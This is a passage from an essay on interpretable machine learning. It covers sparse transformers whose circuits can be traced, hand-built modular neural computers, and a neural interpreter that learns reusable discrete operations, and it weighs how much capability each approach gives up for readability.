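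Other work suggests that the performance lost by requiring a readable program depends on how much the program has to do. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) presents simple programs that swing up a pendulum almost as well as the policies they imitate. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (2020) describes a search with an adjustable penalty on a program's structure. On the task of recognising when a mouse sniffs, a strong penalty produced a simple program of depth 2 with a low F1 score. A program of depth 8 performed about as well as a recurrent network but was harder to interpret than the depth-2 program. Both programs are written in the same readable language, so the language alone does not determine how easy a program is to understand.

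### Measuring readability by counting connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restrict the number of connections in a model, but not what its parts may compute. They trained transformers to predict Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. This left each neuron connected to only a few other parts of the network. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand.

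They plotted each model's capability against its interpretability. Their measure of capability is pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next token of code. To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss on that task at 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They removed a neuron or channel by fixing it at its average value. The weights that still connect the remaining parts form a circuit, and a circuit with fewer connections counts as more interpretable.

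The final measure is the geometric mean of the number of connections across the 20 circuits, which keeps one very large circuit from dominating the result. For example, the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 is 100, whereas their ordinary average is 505.

Keeping fewer nonzero weights in a model of a given size traded capability for interpretability, making the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Wider models improved the whole trade-off curve. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both capability and interpretability. The inclusion argument partly explains this, because the larger model can represent everything the smaller one can by leaving its extra neurons unused. The larger model also has fewer connections per neuron, which makes its circuits easier to separate.

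Gao and colleagues found that, at the same pretraining loss, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model, so the trade-off between capability and interpretability can shift. However, they estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with the same capability. They also found it difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

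The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues used this circuit to predict, correctly, that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar capability.

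This is a demanding test of whether someone understands a mechanism, and few of the module networks were tested in a similar way. But a small circuit doesn't come with named operations. People name a module "count" and then have to check whether it counts, whereas in a sparse transformer they have to find a neuron before they can work out a name for it. This took about a day of a researcher's time per circuit, and some neurons in the circuits also respond to other things elsewhere in the data. The number of connections measures how much there is to explain, but even a circuit with nine connections could compute something people have no word for.

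A circuit also explains only one task. The two neurons and two attention channels that close strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) addresses this limit by examining weights one at a time instead of starting from a task. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

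### Operations built by hand or learned from scratch

People can avoid the problem of finding names by specifying every operation themselves. Leon (2026), in *Modular Neural Computer*, does this with small neural networks whose weights come from calculation instead of training. At each step, a controller network activates exactly one module and selects which memory cells it reads and writes. Each cell holds one number with a known purpose, such as the current position in a list. To find the smallest number in a list, one module computes

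(m, a, i) → (min(m, a), i + 1)

where m is the smallest value so far, a the next number in the list and i its position. The module obtains the minimum exactly, as (m + a − |m − a|)/2. For the list 5, 3, 8, the memory changes as follows:

| Step | Active module | Smallest so far | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | initialise | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | update | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | update | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | stop | 3 | – |

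The result is correct for any list that fits in memory, and a person can name every module and every number. But the system learns nothing from data, so someone must already know the algorithm. Leon also built a version of A\*, a method for finding the shortest route through a network of places, with modules such as *ExpandAction*. Their weights encode the valid steps for one fixed map with seven places. A new map requires new weights, although a reader might expect from the name that *ExpandAction* works on any map.

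At the opposite extreme, *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) presents the Neural Language Interpreter (NLI), which learns its own operations from examples of inputs and outputs, without any programs to train on. One network turns the examples into a sequence of codes from a vocabulary of 512, and another applies the codes one by one to a new input. A penalty on the number of different codes encourages the system to reuse them.

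After training on tasks that shift a list one to five places to the left, NLI used code 231 for a shift of one place and code 476 for a shift of two. It wrote a shift of four as 231, 476, 231. It wrote a shift of eight, which was not in its training data, as four copies of 231 and two of 476. On new shifts of six to ten places, it was 99% accurate, while a transformer that received the same examples as context scored 0%. On combinations of operations that it had been trained on only individually, NLI scored 91%, compared with 13% for the transformer.

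These results depend on a search that NLI runs on each new task. It starts from at least a thousand variations of its first guess and uses gradients to improve them until they reproduce the examples. Without the search, its accuracy on the new shifts was also 0%. Without the restriction to discrete codes, accuracy on new tasks fell from 97% to between 1% and 5%. Limiting the system to a small set of reusable operations therefore helped it generalise, although nobody had named them.

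People can work out what 231 means only by running it, and a list shift is about the easiest case. Macfarlane and colleagues give no such dictionary for their harder tests with sorting, filtering and arithmetic. The codes may not describe a run completely, because NLI executes the soft mixture that the search ends with instead of rounding it to single codes. The invented language is also less expressive than ordinary code in some ways. It has no conditions, and its operations take no arguments, so the system has to build a shift of eight from smaller shifts where a programmer would write shift(8).
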